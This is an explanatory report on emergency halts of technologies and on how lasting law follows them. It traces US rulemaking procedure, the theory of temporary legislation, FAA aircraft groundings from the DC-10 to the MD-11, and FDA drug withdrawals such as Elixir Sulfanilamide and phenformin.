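# Emergency Halts and Lasting Law after Technology Disasters

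## What an emergency halt is and how it differs from a statute or a rule

An emergency halt stops the use or sale of a technology within days or weeks, under existing law. A government may impose it, or a company may agree to it. Governments have halted airliners after crashes, medicines after deaths, nuclear reactors after meltdowns and, in the past few years, AI systems. Lasting law is a statute or final agency rule that stays in force until someone repeals or replaces it. A halt applies to one product or activity and then ends, whereas a statute or rule applies to everyone in the industry, including companies that do not exist yet. The halt usually comes first, and lasting law may follow years later or not at all.

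### The forms of halt

Halts take four main forms. A grounding forbids flights by a type of aircraft, as when the United States grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019. A moratorium temporarily stops an activity or the granting of licences for it. It often leaves existing operations alone, so a government can stop issuing drilling permits without shutting wells that already produce oil. In a recall, the maker removes or repairs products that customers already own, either on a regulator's order or by its own decision. A temporary ban forbids the sale, supply or use of a product for a set period or until its maker satisfies some condition, as when a country blocks a chatbot until the developer explains how it handles personal data. The forms can overlap, since a regulator that bans a medicine will probably also want pharmacies to return their stock.

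Officials can also make a request without legal force, which asks the recipient to stop but which the recipient may lawfully refuse. A company may comply anyway, perhaps because the regulator could soon issue an order or because its customers have already lost confidence. Officials can make such a request quickly because they don't have to prove anything first, but the company can resume whenever it likes.

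### The parts of a halting power

A statute that lets officials stop a technology must specify who may act and on what grounds. The power may belong to an agency head, a minister or a court, and it applies only to what the statute covers, so an aviation regulator can stop an aircraft but not a chatbot. Before acting, the holder of the power must make a finding, a formal conclusion that the facts meet the statute's test, for example that a product poses an imminent danger to life. The test determines how early the holder can act. A regulator who needs proof that the product caused the harm must wait for the investigators, but if reasonable suspicion is enough, two similar accidents in a few months may justify a halt.

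The statute, or the constitutional law behind it, also determines whether the affected company gets a hearing before the order takes effect. The hearing usually comes first in ordinary licensing disputes, but under emergency powers the company commonly has to stop at once and argue its case afterwards.

An emergency halt may last for a fixed number of days or until further notice. Its exit condition is what must happen before it ends, such as an approved repair, a court ruling or an expiry date. This condition determines who has to act. When a grounding lasts until the regulator approves a repair, the aircraft stay on the ground if the regulator does nothing, and the manufacturer has good reason to produce a repair because it loses money every day. An order that expires after 90 days puts the burden on the regulator, because the product goes back into use unless the regulator acts.

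Finally, a court may review the halt. American courts commonly ask whether the agency acted reasonably and explained itself reasonably, without substituting their own view of the policy. The test is fairly forgiving, but agencies can fail it. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes a case in which they did. In December 2025, a federal district court in Massachusetts rejected orders pausing all federal authorisations for wind energy. The agencies had explained that the president directed the pause. The court held that this was not enough, and that the agencies had failed to consider other options or the interests of people who had relied on the earlier policy. That pause did not follow a disaster. A regulator responding to a disaster would still have to explain its halt, though it would have a better explanation to give.

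### How the United States makes lasting law

Congress makes a statute when the House and the Senate pass a bill in identical words and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Committees can let the bill die well before that. An agency makes a rule under authority from Congress, and the rule binds the public as a statute does.

Agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, a process set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) describes the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, describing the proposed rule and the legal authority for it. Anyone interested may send in data, views or arguments. The agency must consider them, publish a final rule with a statement of its basis and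 purpose, and then generally wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. For major rules, broadly those with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more, another statute generally extends the wait to 60 days. To amend or repeal the rule later, the agency must go through the same steps again.

Many halts need none of this. The Congressional Research Service's *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* explains that the Act has separate procedures for rulemaking and adjudication. An order that tells one company to stop selling one product will often count as adjudication, which is a decision in a particular case. A halt that binds every operator in an industry is more likely to need a rule, and then the agency has to find a faster way to make one.

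That faster way is the "good cause" exception. An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and briefly explains why in the rule. As early as 1947, the attorney general's manual on the Act gave the example of an air-safety board that learns from an accident investigation that it must change its rules without delay.

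Courts still read the exception narrowly, requiring facts in the agency's record rather than speculation about what might go wrong. A federal appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue safety rules for Hawaiian helicopter operators without notice after seven fatal accidents in nine months. The same court had earlier refused the exception when the FAA waited two years before issuing what it called emergency rules. Other courts have treated delays of six to eight months as evidence that there was no emergency, although the Supreme Court excused two months of preparation for a COVID-19 vaccination rule. An agency can therefore use the exception for only a limited time after a disaster. Courts have also held that a rule's temporary status cannot by itself justify skipping comment.

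When agencies use the exception in an emergency, they often issue an interim final rule, which binds from the day of publication, and invite comments afterwards. The Act does not mention interim final rules, which agencies developed in practice. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements in government procedure, encourages their use. Its *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) advises agencies to allow at least 30 days for comments, and in most cases 60, and then to publish a new final rule that confirms, changes or withdraws the interim one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of the major interim final rules it reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025.

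Agencies often never issue the new final rule. A 2020 analysis by Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum, a think tank, found that agencies had not replaced 69 percent of the Obama administration's interim final rules or 82 percent of the first Trump administration's, according to the Congressional Research Service. The second figure probably overstates the neglect, because some of those rules were only months old when Bosch counted. Even so, the label "interim" is a poor guide to how long such a rule will last. One bill before the 2023–2024 Congress would have made these rules expire within 180 days unless the agency had begun ordinary rulemaking.

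Replacing an interim rule with a final one can protect an agency in court. Judges will usually strike down an interim rule if they find no good cause for it. But once a final rule has replaced it, they may dismiss the challenge as moot, and since a 2020 Supreme Court decision they are likely to accept comments taken afterwards as sufficient. Courts' handling of these challenges still varies. Hart-Curran and Kranz compare two interim rules that the Environmental Protection Agency issued in July 2025 to postpone pollution deadlines. The agency made both final that December. The court hearing the challenge to the oil and gas rule dismissed the case against the interim version, while in the iron and steel case the court combined the challenge to the interim rule with the challenge to the final one. Seidenfeld (2023) worries that a final rule that follows an interim one might be worse than the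 rule the agency would have written had it heard from the public first.

An interim final rule with no expiry date is in practice lasting law, despite its name. Anyone recording when a government responded should give both the date of the interim rule and the date of any final rule that replaces it.

### Measuring the response

Three intervals describe how fast a government reacts and how long the reaction lasts. Time to halt runs from the triggering event to the halt. Length of halt runs from the start of the halt to the return of general use, with any partial return noted. Time to law runs from the triggering event to when the government enacts a statute or issues a final rule.

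All three depend on where the count starts and stops. Suppose a company's home battery catches fire on day 0 and kills one person. On day 120 a second fire kills nine, and on day 123 the regulator bans use of the model. It approves a repair and lifts the order on day 303, but electricians need until day 483 to fix most of the batteries. Congress passes a battery-safety statute on day 853, and the regulator issues the detailed final rule on day 1,218.

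| Interval | Counting from | Counting to | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | First fire | Order | 123 |
| Time to halt | Second fire | Order | 3 |
| Length of halt | Order | Lifting of the order | 180 |
| Length of halt | Order | General use again | 360 |
| Time to law | First fire | Statute | 853 |
| Time to law | Second fire | Statute | 733 |
| Time to law | Second fire | Final rule | 1,098 |

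The regulator's supporters can correctly say that it acted in three days, counting from the second fire, and its critics that it took four months, counting from the first. The first fire is the better starting point if it already gave the regulator grounds to act, and the second is better if no one could see a pattern until then. The halt is best measured to the return of general use, because an owner whose battery is still disconnected can't use it even after the order is lifted. If the company had stopped sales on day 121 because the regulator asked it to, one could also argue that the halt started earlier.

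### What temporary measures do to the making of law

A halt is a temporary measure. The fullest theory of such measures is about a related kind, statutes with an end date, often called sunset clauses. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) starts by observing that temporary and permanent statutes differ formally only in what happens if Congress does nothing. The permanent statute continues and the temporary one expires. Because Congress finds it hard to pass anything, this small difference has large effects.

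A legislature that must vote on a temporary statute again in three years can use what it learns in the meantime. This is most useful when its first decision was likely to be wrong, which Gersen thinks applies especially to newly recognised risks. People tend to judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, so a recent plane crash makes flying seem more dangerous than it is, and politicians feel pressure to act while fear is at its height. A temporary statute lets them act without a long-term commitment. Repeated votes may also keep lobbyists more honest, because a legislature that catches them misleading it can punish them at the next renewal.

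The other effects concern bargaining. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to some industry, and each year's benefit counts for only a fraction δ of the year before. If nobody ever repeals the law, it is worth *v*/(1 − δ). With *v* at 1 and δ at 0.9 that comes to 10, whereas a law that certainly ends after three years is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. Gersen reasons that a temporary law should be cheaper to obtain because less is at stake, and it is almost certainly easier to pass. But it needs a second vote to continue, and its opponents can block a renewal more easily than they could win a repeal. The end date also forces the subject onto a later Congress's agenda. In 1992 expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of committee chairs.

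Congress lets some temporary laws lapse at their end date and extends others or makes them permanent. It let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years. In the late 1980s it passed a stopgap law to protect the medical benefits of retirees whose former employers had gone bankrupt, and then made it permanent. It also extended a tax credit for hiring despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on whom employers hired. The tax credit case counts against the argument about learning, since Congress had the information and did not use it. Gersen concedes this, and concludes only that neither automatic renewal nor automatic lapse is the norm.

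Gersen's own case study is mixed too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress took six weeks to pass the USA PATRIOT Act, many of whose provisions had an end date, but about fifteen months to pass a temporary federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. By then, private insurers had begun to return to the market. The industry's testimony was also incomplete, despite the prospect of a renewal vote. Insurers told Congress that terrorism was uniquely hard to insure but did not emphasise that they had sought similar federal help with natural disasters for years. Kysar (2011) goes further and denies that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen's evidence supports little more than the claim that an end date creates an opportunity to learn.

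Temporary measures might also change behaviour permanently. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, propose temporary law as a kind of "nudge", a way of steering people without taking away their freedom of choice. If a manufacturer keeps the safer design it adopted during a halt, the halt has achieved some of what a statute would have required.

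Gersen's theory has to be applied to halts carefully, because halts differ in what happens if nobody acts. A halt with an expiry date ends, as a temporary statute would. One that lasts until the regulator approves a repair continues, and it can end without any vote in Congress.

A halt could therefore be expected either to help or to hurt the chances of lasting law. On one view, it helps by allowing time. With the product out of use, investigators can find the cause, the agency can hear from the public before it writes the rule, and Congress can legislate on evidence instead of fear. On the other view, it hurts by removing the pressure to legislate. The danger has visibly stopped, the company wants its product back more than it wants a statute, and the public has moved on by the time the regulator approves the repair. On both views, fear fades. Gersen counts that as a benefit because it guards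 against overreaction, but it may also leave a bill without the votes it needs. A successful halt may also make it harder to issue a rule quickly, since an agency that has already removed the danger will have more trouble persuading a court that it has no time for public comments.

Halts may give lawmakers and regulators time to write permanent law, or they may remove the pressure to write it. Timing is better evidence of which is true than a count of the halts that led to law, which cannot settle the question because a terrible accident makes both a long halt and a new statute more likely. If halts provide time, drafting should continue while the product is out of use and end in a statute or a rule. If they remove the pressure, bills and proposed rules should stall once the halt begins or once the product returns. How a halt ends also matters. An emergency safety standard with a fixed expiry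 gives its regulator a deadline for writing the permanent rule, but a halt that ends with a repair sets no such deadline.

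## Aircraft groundings from the DC-10 to the MD-11

Aircraft groundings usually end with an approved repair. The FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979, the Boeing 787 in 2013, the 737 MAX in 2019, one version of the 737 MAX again in 2024, and the MD-11 in 2025. It cleared all of them to fly again without waiting for Congress. It already had the powers it used, and it can use them without knowing why an aircraft crashed. The cases differ mostly in how much evidence officials wanted before they acted and how long the repair took.

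### How the FAA can ground an aircraft

An airliner needs a type certificate, which approves its design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft matches that design and is safe to operate. The FAA can act against either certificate, or forbid flight while leaving both in place.

The FAA's usual tool is the airworthiness directive, a rule that requires the owners of a given model to inspect it, repair it or stop flying it. The FAA issues directives under section 44701 of title 49 of the US Code, which requires it to make the rules it finds necessary for safety in air commerce. Before issuing one, it must find that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. Most directives go through notice and comment. In an emergency, the FAA relies on the good cause exception to skip that step and sends the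 directive straight to the owners it knows of, binding them once they receive it. It then publishes the directive in the *Federal Register* to bind everyone else.

The FAA can also suspend or revoke a certificate under section 44709, formerly section 609 of the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, if it finds after an inspection or investigation that safety in air commerce and the public interest require it. The certificate holder may appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates accidents. An appeal normally puts the suspension on hold unless the FAA declares an emergency. The holder can ask the board to review that declaration. The board must complete the review within five days and decide the appeal itself within 60 days.

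The broadest power is the emergency order, under section 46105(c), formerly section 1005(a) of the 1958 act. If the FAA's administrator believes an emergency related to air safety requires immediate action, the administrator may issue orders or regulations at once, with or without notice. The FAA must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. This power doesn't depend on a certificate or on a defect in a design.

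### The DC-10, 1979

On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing. The engine severed hydraulic and electrical lines, and a set of slats retracted. Slats are panels along the front edge of a wing that help it produce lift at low speed. The crew slowed down, normally the right response to losing an engine, but they did not know that the damaged wing needed more speed to stay in the air. The wing stalled and the aircraft rolled into the ground. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. Judge Robb's 1981 federal appeals court opinion in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* recounts the crash and the grounding, with dates.

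On 28 May the FAA told operators to check the pylon mountings, and on 29 May it grounded the US fleet until they had made more thorough checks. By 2 June the NTSB had linked a pattern of cracks to a maintenance shortcut. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, recommended removing the engine before the pylon. Some mechanics instead removed both as one unit with a forklift, and a misalignment of a fraction of an inch when they put it back could crack the mounting. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, the FAA administrator, Langhorne Bond, then grounded only the aircraft that mechanics had serviced this way.

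The Airline Passengers Association, a Texas company that sold flight insurance and memberships to travellers, brought two actions in federal court in Washington to make the FAA ground every DC-10, and the FAA opposed it. One judge deferred to the agency, but another, Aubrey Robinson, ordered the grounding shortly before the FAA issued its own order.

The effect of the court order is hard to judge because new evidence arrived at almost the same time. On the evening of 5 June the FAA confirmed that two more American Airlines DC-10s had cracks in their pylon mounts that the first inspections had missed. Bond made the decision at 2:20 the next morning, twelve days after the crash. The emergency order, which the NTSB's 1979 report on the accident reproduces in part, relies on the cracks and on an audit of the aircraft's certification records, which suggested that the pylon might not comply with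 the FAA's rule on metal fatigue.

Bond suspended the type certificate under section 609 and made the suspension immediate under section 1005(a). To do so, he had to find only "reason to believe" that the DC-10 "may not" meet the requirements for a type certificate. The suspension had no expiry date and would last until he found that the aircraft did meet them. Later the same day, the FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 40* banned every DC-10 from US airspace, including those registered abroad. The Time article reported 138 grounded aircraft in the United States and 132 elsewhere, and put the airlines' losses at about $5 million a day.

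In July William Fowler, an administrative law judge at the NTSB, ruled that the suspension should end within 48 hours unless the FAA appealed. *Blow to DC10 hopes*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, quotes the FAA's lawyer as saying that the agency would appeal, and that the second order, a separate ban, would keep the aircraft on the ground in any case.

European regulators acted sooner to return the DC-10 to service. They agreed a special inspection and maintenance programme, under which Britain resumed DC-10 flights on 19 June, and other European countries took similar action. The United States still refused to let those aircraft in. European airlines sued, and the appeals court ruled for them in 1981, about two years after the ban ended. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, a country must recognise another's airworthiness certificates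 if they meet the treaty's minimum standards. The FAA had argued that the case was moot, but Robb replied that such orders end too soon to be litigated while in force and that the airlines could reasonably expect another one. A regulator can therefore exceed its powers in a short halt without a court ruling in time to end it.

The FAA restored the type certificate on 13 July, after 37 days. On the same day it issued directives requiring several inspections and changes before each aircraft flew again. Operators had to inspect the slat system, and again at least every 600 flying hours. They also had to change the stall warning so that it accounted for the slats' position on both wings. On 30 July the FAA proposed a further directive, through ordinary notice and comment, to require a second stick shaker, a device that vibrates a pilot's controls before a stall. According to The Air Current's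 *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*, the first officer's stick shaker was an optional extra, and American had not bought it for the aircraft that crashed.

### The Boeing 787, 2013

The FAA did not ground another airliner type until January 2013. On 7 January a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston after its passengers had left. On 16 January a battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. Both airlines stopped flying their 787s, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the same day. The directive applied only to United Airlines' six 787s, but other regulators followed and the world fleet of 50 stopped flying.

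The battery failures had killed no one, and their cause was unknown. The directive prohibited flights until operators modified the battery system, or took other action, using an FAA-approved method. No such method existed yet, so Boeing had to devise one.

Boeing designed the repair on the assumption that a battery cell might fail again. It put more insulation between the cells, narrowed the battery's charging limits, and enclosed the battery in a steel case that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The FAA approved the design on 19 April and published a directive requiring it on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding began. Ethiopian Airlines was the first to resume passenger flights, the next day, and United followed on 20 May.

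The accident investigators had not finished by then. The NTSB published its findings on the Boston fire in late 2014, and Japanese investigators reported that year that they could not establish the root cause of the Takamatsu failure. A grounding can therefore end before anyone has explained the fault, if engineers can show that a repeat would not endanger the aircraft. This standard is reasonable for a battery in a box, but it would be harder to meet for a fault that could occur in many forms.

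### The 737 MAX, 2019 to 2020

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The FAA acted after the first crash but did not ground the aircraft. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive that added instructions to the flight manual for pilots to follow if the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let flights continue while Boeing revised the software. A House committee made the analysis public a year later.

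After the second crash, China suspended flights of the aircraft because the two accidents were similar and both involved nearly new planes. The EU's aviation regulator followed a day later and described its suspension as a precaution. The FAA said on 12 March that its review had found no basis for a grounding. The next day, its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, issued an emergency order prohibiting US airlines from flying the aircraft and barring it from flying in US territory. The FAA cited evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data that showed the two flights had followed similar paths.

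| Authority | Date of halt | Days from first crash | Days from second crash | Cleared to fly | Days from halt to clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 133 | 1 | 2 December 2021 | 997 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 134 | 2 | 27 January 2021 | 687 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 135 | 3 | 18 November 2020 | 616 |

The FAA grounded the MAX only two days after China did. But the response is better measured from the first crash, because by December 2018 the agency had itself estimated that the danger was serious and recurring. By that measure, all three authorities took more than four months to act. The FAA could lawfully have grounded the MAX in November 2018, since it had already found an unsafe condition in order to issue its directive. It judged that a warning to pilots would be enough until the new software was ready, but the Ethiopian crash showed that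 the warning was not enough.

The repair took far longer than the 787's. Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compared the aircraft's two sensors, acted only once each time they showed the nose too high, and left the pilots enough control to override it. Before returning each aircraft to service, operators also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly it without passengers. Pilots needed new training. The FAA published the changes as a proposed directive in August 2020 and took public comments for 45 days. It issued the final directive on 18 November and rescinded the emergency order. On 29 December, American Airlines became the first US airline to carry passengers on the aircraft again.

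The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, 39 days after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. In it, Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who certify aircraft on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

### The 737-9 door plug, 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a longer version of the MAX, minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit the airline did not need. Nobody died. Alaska stopped flying its 737-9s that night, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive covering 171 aircraft worldwide with the same plug.

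Like the 787 directive, this one barred flight until an operator had inspected the aircraft and corrected any fault by an approved method. The obvious method this time was to open the panel and look, but the FAA withheld approval until it had data from inspections of 40 aircraft. On 24 January it approved a procedure for checking the bolts, tracks and fittings and tightening the fasteners. Alaska resumed flights two days later. On 6 February the NTSB reported that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place appeared to have been missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory.

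The 737-9 grounding lasted 18 days because a mechanic could determine in hours whether an aircraft was safe. Congress acted on one lesson from the accident in May 2024, when a general law renewing the FAA's authority required cockpit voice recorders to keep 25 hours of sound. The Alaska aircraft's two-hour recorder had recorded over the event. The requirement is unrelated to door plugs, and by then the 737-9 had been flying again for almost four months.

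### The MD-11, 2025 to 2026

The MD-11 is a cargo aircraft developed from the DC-10. On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 lost its left engine and pylon during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed into a business district beside the airport. Three crew members and twelve people on the ground died.

Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, recommended that airlines stop flying the MD-11, and they did. The FAA's emergency directive of 8 November made that voluntary grounding mandatory, as Broderick reported in *FAA Orders Immediate Inspections Of MD-11 Engine Pylons*. Six days later the FAA extended it to the DC-10 and the MD-10, a modernised DC-10, because their pylons had a similar design. The published version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), covered 167 aircraft registered in the United States and stated that the cause was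 still under investigation. The FAA had found only that an unsafe condition existed and was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It called the directive an interim action and invited comments until 8 January 2026, two months after the grounding had begun.

Investigators found fatigue cracks around a bearing in the mount that connects the pylon to the wing. Boeing had warned operators in 2011 that the part had failed on three other aircraft, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. Newsday's *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026) reported that UPS never required the detailed inspections that Boeing had recommended and that could have found the problem. The FAA could have required such inspections through an ordinary directive at any time after 2011.

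FedEx and Boeing developed a replacement part. While the FAA was reviewing the repair, Morgan McGarvey, a congressman from Kentucky, urged it in a letter of 24 April 2026 to ground the MD-11 for good by issuing another emergency directive, which it could do without a new law. The FAA instead approved Boeing's procedure in early May. Airlines had to replace the bearing before flying an aircraft, and FedEx also put its pilots through refresher training. On Sunday 10 May, FedEx flew its first commercial MD-11 services since the crash, as Kulisch reported in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. That was 183 days after the FAA's first directive and nine days before the NTSB opened its investigative hearing on the crash.

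The MD-11 took months longer to return to general use. Nearly two months after the clearance, FedEx had only four MD-11s flying and 25 still to return, and had retired five others, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reported that most of the fleet was back by 30 September. On 2 December, aero.de's *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026) counted 24 of 28 in use, though BNN Bloomberg gives a fleet of 29.

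As of December 2026, the MD-11 is flying again, but with fewer operators. UPS retired its MD-11 fleet after the crash, although the FAA did not require any operator to do so. That leaves FedEx and the smaller Western Global Airlines. FedEx plans to keep its MD-11s until 2032 and has ordered 16 Boeing 777 freighters as it prepares for their retirement. One of FedEx's MD-11s overran a runway at Miami in late November 2026, and the NTSB is investigating.

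### Why the aircraft returned without new law

| Aircraft | Time to halt | FAA halt | FAA clearance | Days from halt to clearance | Return to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | 12 days | 6 June 1979 | 13 July 1979 | 37 | European fleets from 19 June |
| 787 | 9 days from first battery failure, same day as second | 16 January 2013 | 26 April 2013 | 100 | United from 20 May |
| 737 MAX | 135 days from first crash, 3 from second | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 616 | American from 29 December |
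| 737-9 | 1 day | 6 January 2024 | 24 January 2024 | 18 | Alaska from 26 January |
| MD-11 | 4 days | 8 November 2025 | early May 2026 | about 183 | Most of FedEx's fleet by 30 September |

The FAA had already approved the design of every one of these aircraft against written standards. For large airliners, these standards are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers matters such as how much load a wing must bear and what must still work after a part breaks. When something fails, the FAA and the manufacturer therefore don't have to argue about what "safe" means before starting a repair. The manufacturer proposes a change and supplies tests and calculations, FAA engineers check them against the standards, and the FAA approves the change or sends it back. Mechanics then modify the aircraft one at a time, and each returns to service when its own work is done.

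Because a grounding continues until the FAA approves the repair, the agency also has little need of a statute to strengthen its position.

An airworthiness directive is legally a rule, and a directive that requires a repair has no expiry date, so the 787 and MAX groundings ended in lasting law in a narrow sense. But a directive covers only the models it names. The 1979 directives addressed the faults investigators had found in the DC-10. In 2025, an engine and pylon came off an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, because of a different fault.

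The system is much weaker when certification is itself part of the problem. The FAA had approved the MAX with MCAS in it, and fixing the software did not change the approval process. This best explains why the MAX led to its own statute and the DC-10 did not, although the DC-10 crash killed 273 people. Congress also used the grounding period to work on legislation. The House passed its certification bill on 17 November 2020, the day before the FAA cleared the aircraft, and the bill still became law the next month. This counts against the view that halts remove the pressure to legislate, though 346 deaths and a 20-month grounding kept the subject in the news as an 18-day grounding could not.

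The FAA can also tighten its supervision without Congress. It took over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft from Boeing in 2019, and for new 787s in 2022. It began sharing the work with Boeing again in September 2025. After finding that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, it handed the work back to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA 2026). These controls outlasted both groundings by years, but the FAA could end them on its own, whereas only Congress can repeal the 2020 act.

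## Withdrawals of medicines and a pesticide

In the autumn of 1937, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to remove a poisonous medicine from the market, but it had no power comparable to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. The medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, was a raspberry-flavoured liquid form of an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its maker, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The law did not require safety tests, and selling a toxic drug was not illegal (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

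Massengill sent out the first bottles in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association received reports of deaths from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its laboratory identified the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. FDA headquarters heard of the deaths on 14 October from a New York physician. Massengill had already asked salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, but had not told them it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, blunter message and assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the bottles. With help from state and local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Patients drank the rest, and more than 100 of them died.

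The FDA could seize the bottles only because of their label. "Elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not, so the FDA could charge misbranding under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906. It made 25 seizures on that charge, which took the medicine off shelves even though the offence concerned only its label. Privacy regulators have since used data-protection law against a chatbot in a similar way. The FDA was lucky that such a dangerous medicine was also misnamed, because it would have had no legal authority to recover the same liquid if Massengill had called it a "solution". The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained of having to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and called for a law requiring medicines to be safe.

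A bill to replace the 1906 act had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the first reports from Tulsa. The new act required proof that a drug was safe before it could be released. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this changed the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones.

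Congress still faced pressure to legislate after the elixir was recovered, but its task was unusually easy. The bill already existed, and its supporters and opponents had settled most of their disagreements by 1937. Campbell could also argue, as a regulator with adequate powers could not, that a gap in the law had almost left the FDA powerless.

### What the FDA can order and when it must ask

The FDA can now order recalls of food, medical devices, tobacco, cosmetics and certain biologics (medicines made from living material, such as vaccines and gene therapies). Mettler adds in *Modernizing the Recall Process for a Healthier America* that the agency first gives the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily, and that most recalls are voluntary.

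Congress added products one at a time to the list of those the FDA can order recalled. In 2010 the list covered infant formula, medical devices, human tissue products and tobacco, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products*. Congress added other food in January 2011. To order a food recall under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority*, the FDA must find a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or misbranded and that it will cause serious harm to health. Section 262 of title 42 of the U.S. Code provides for the recall of a batch or other quantity of a biologic that presents an imminent hazard.

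Most ordinary medicines are still not on the list. When the FDA wants one off the market quickly, it usually asks the manufacturers to withdraw it. In April 2020, for example, it wrote to every manufacturer of ranitidine, a heartburn drug sold as Zantac, with that request. The FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) gave this example after a federal judge in Louisiana asked what the agency could do at once if it found a drug unsafe. The brief said the agency could issue no "interim orders" apart from a suspension by the health secretary.

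The FDA's other powers over approved drugs take longer to use. If new evidence shows that a label needs a warning, the FDA notifies the company, which has 30 days to respond. If they disagree, they can discuss the change for up to 30 more days, and the FDA then has 15 days to order it. A company that resists can delay the order for about 75 days and then appeal. Restrictions on how doctors prescribe a drug or pharmacies dispense it can take longer still. The FDA can give the company 120 days to propose them and then has up to 180 days to review the proposal.

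### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard" power

If the health secretary finds that a drug poses "an imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary can suspend its approval immediately. The company gets prompt notice and a chance at an expedited hearing, but only after the suspension begins. Congress let the secretary delegate most powers over drugs to the FDA but specifically prohibited delegating this one.

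Joseph Califano, then secretary of health, education and welfare, used it in 1977 against phenformin, a pill that lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes. Phenformin could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976 the FDA's expert advisers had unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. The following April a consumer organisation, the Health Research Group, petitioned Califano to suspend it. The FDA began an ordinary withdrawal in May and held a public hearing. Califano signed the suspension on 25 July, 94 days after the petition.

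Califano's order let sales continue for 90 days so that doctors and patients could change treatments, and he arranged limited distribution for the few patients whose benefit from the drug outweighed the risk. The FDA estimated that phenformin was killing 4 to 60 people a month, so 12 to 180 people could have died during the phase-out if use had continued unchanged. An ordinary withdrawal would have taken another six to twelve months.

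Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that a hazard could hardly be imminent when the government had long had much of the data, and that the statute did not allow a suspension with a 90-day delay. Corcoran (1977), in *Forsham v. Califano*, refused to block the order on 25 October, two days after the deadline for ending general sales.

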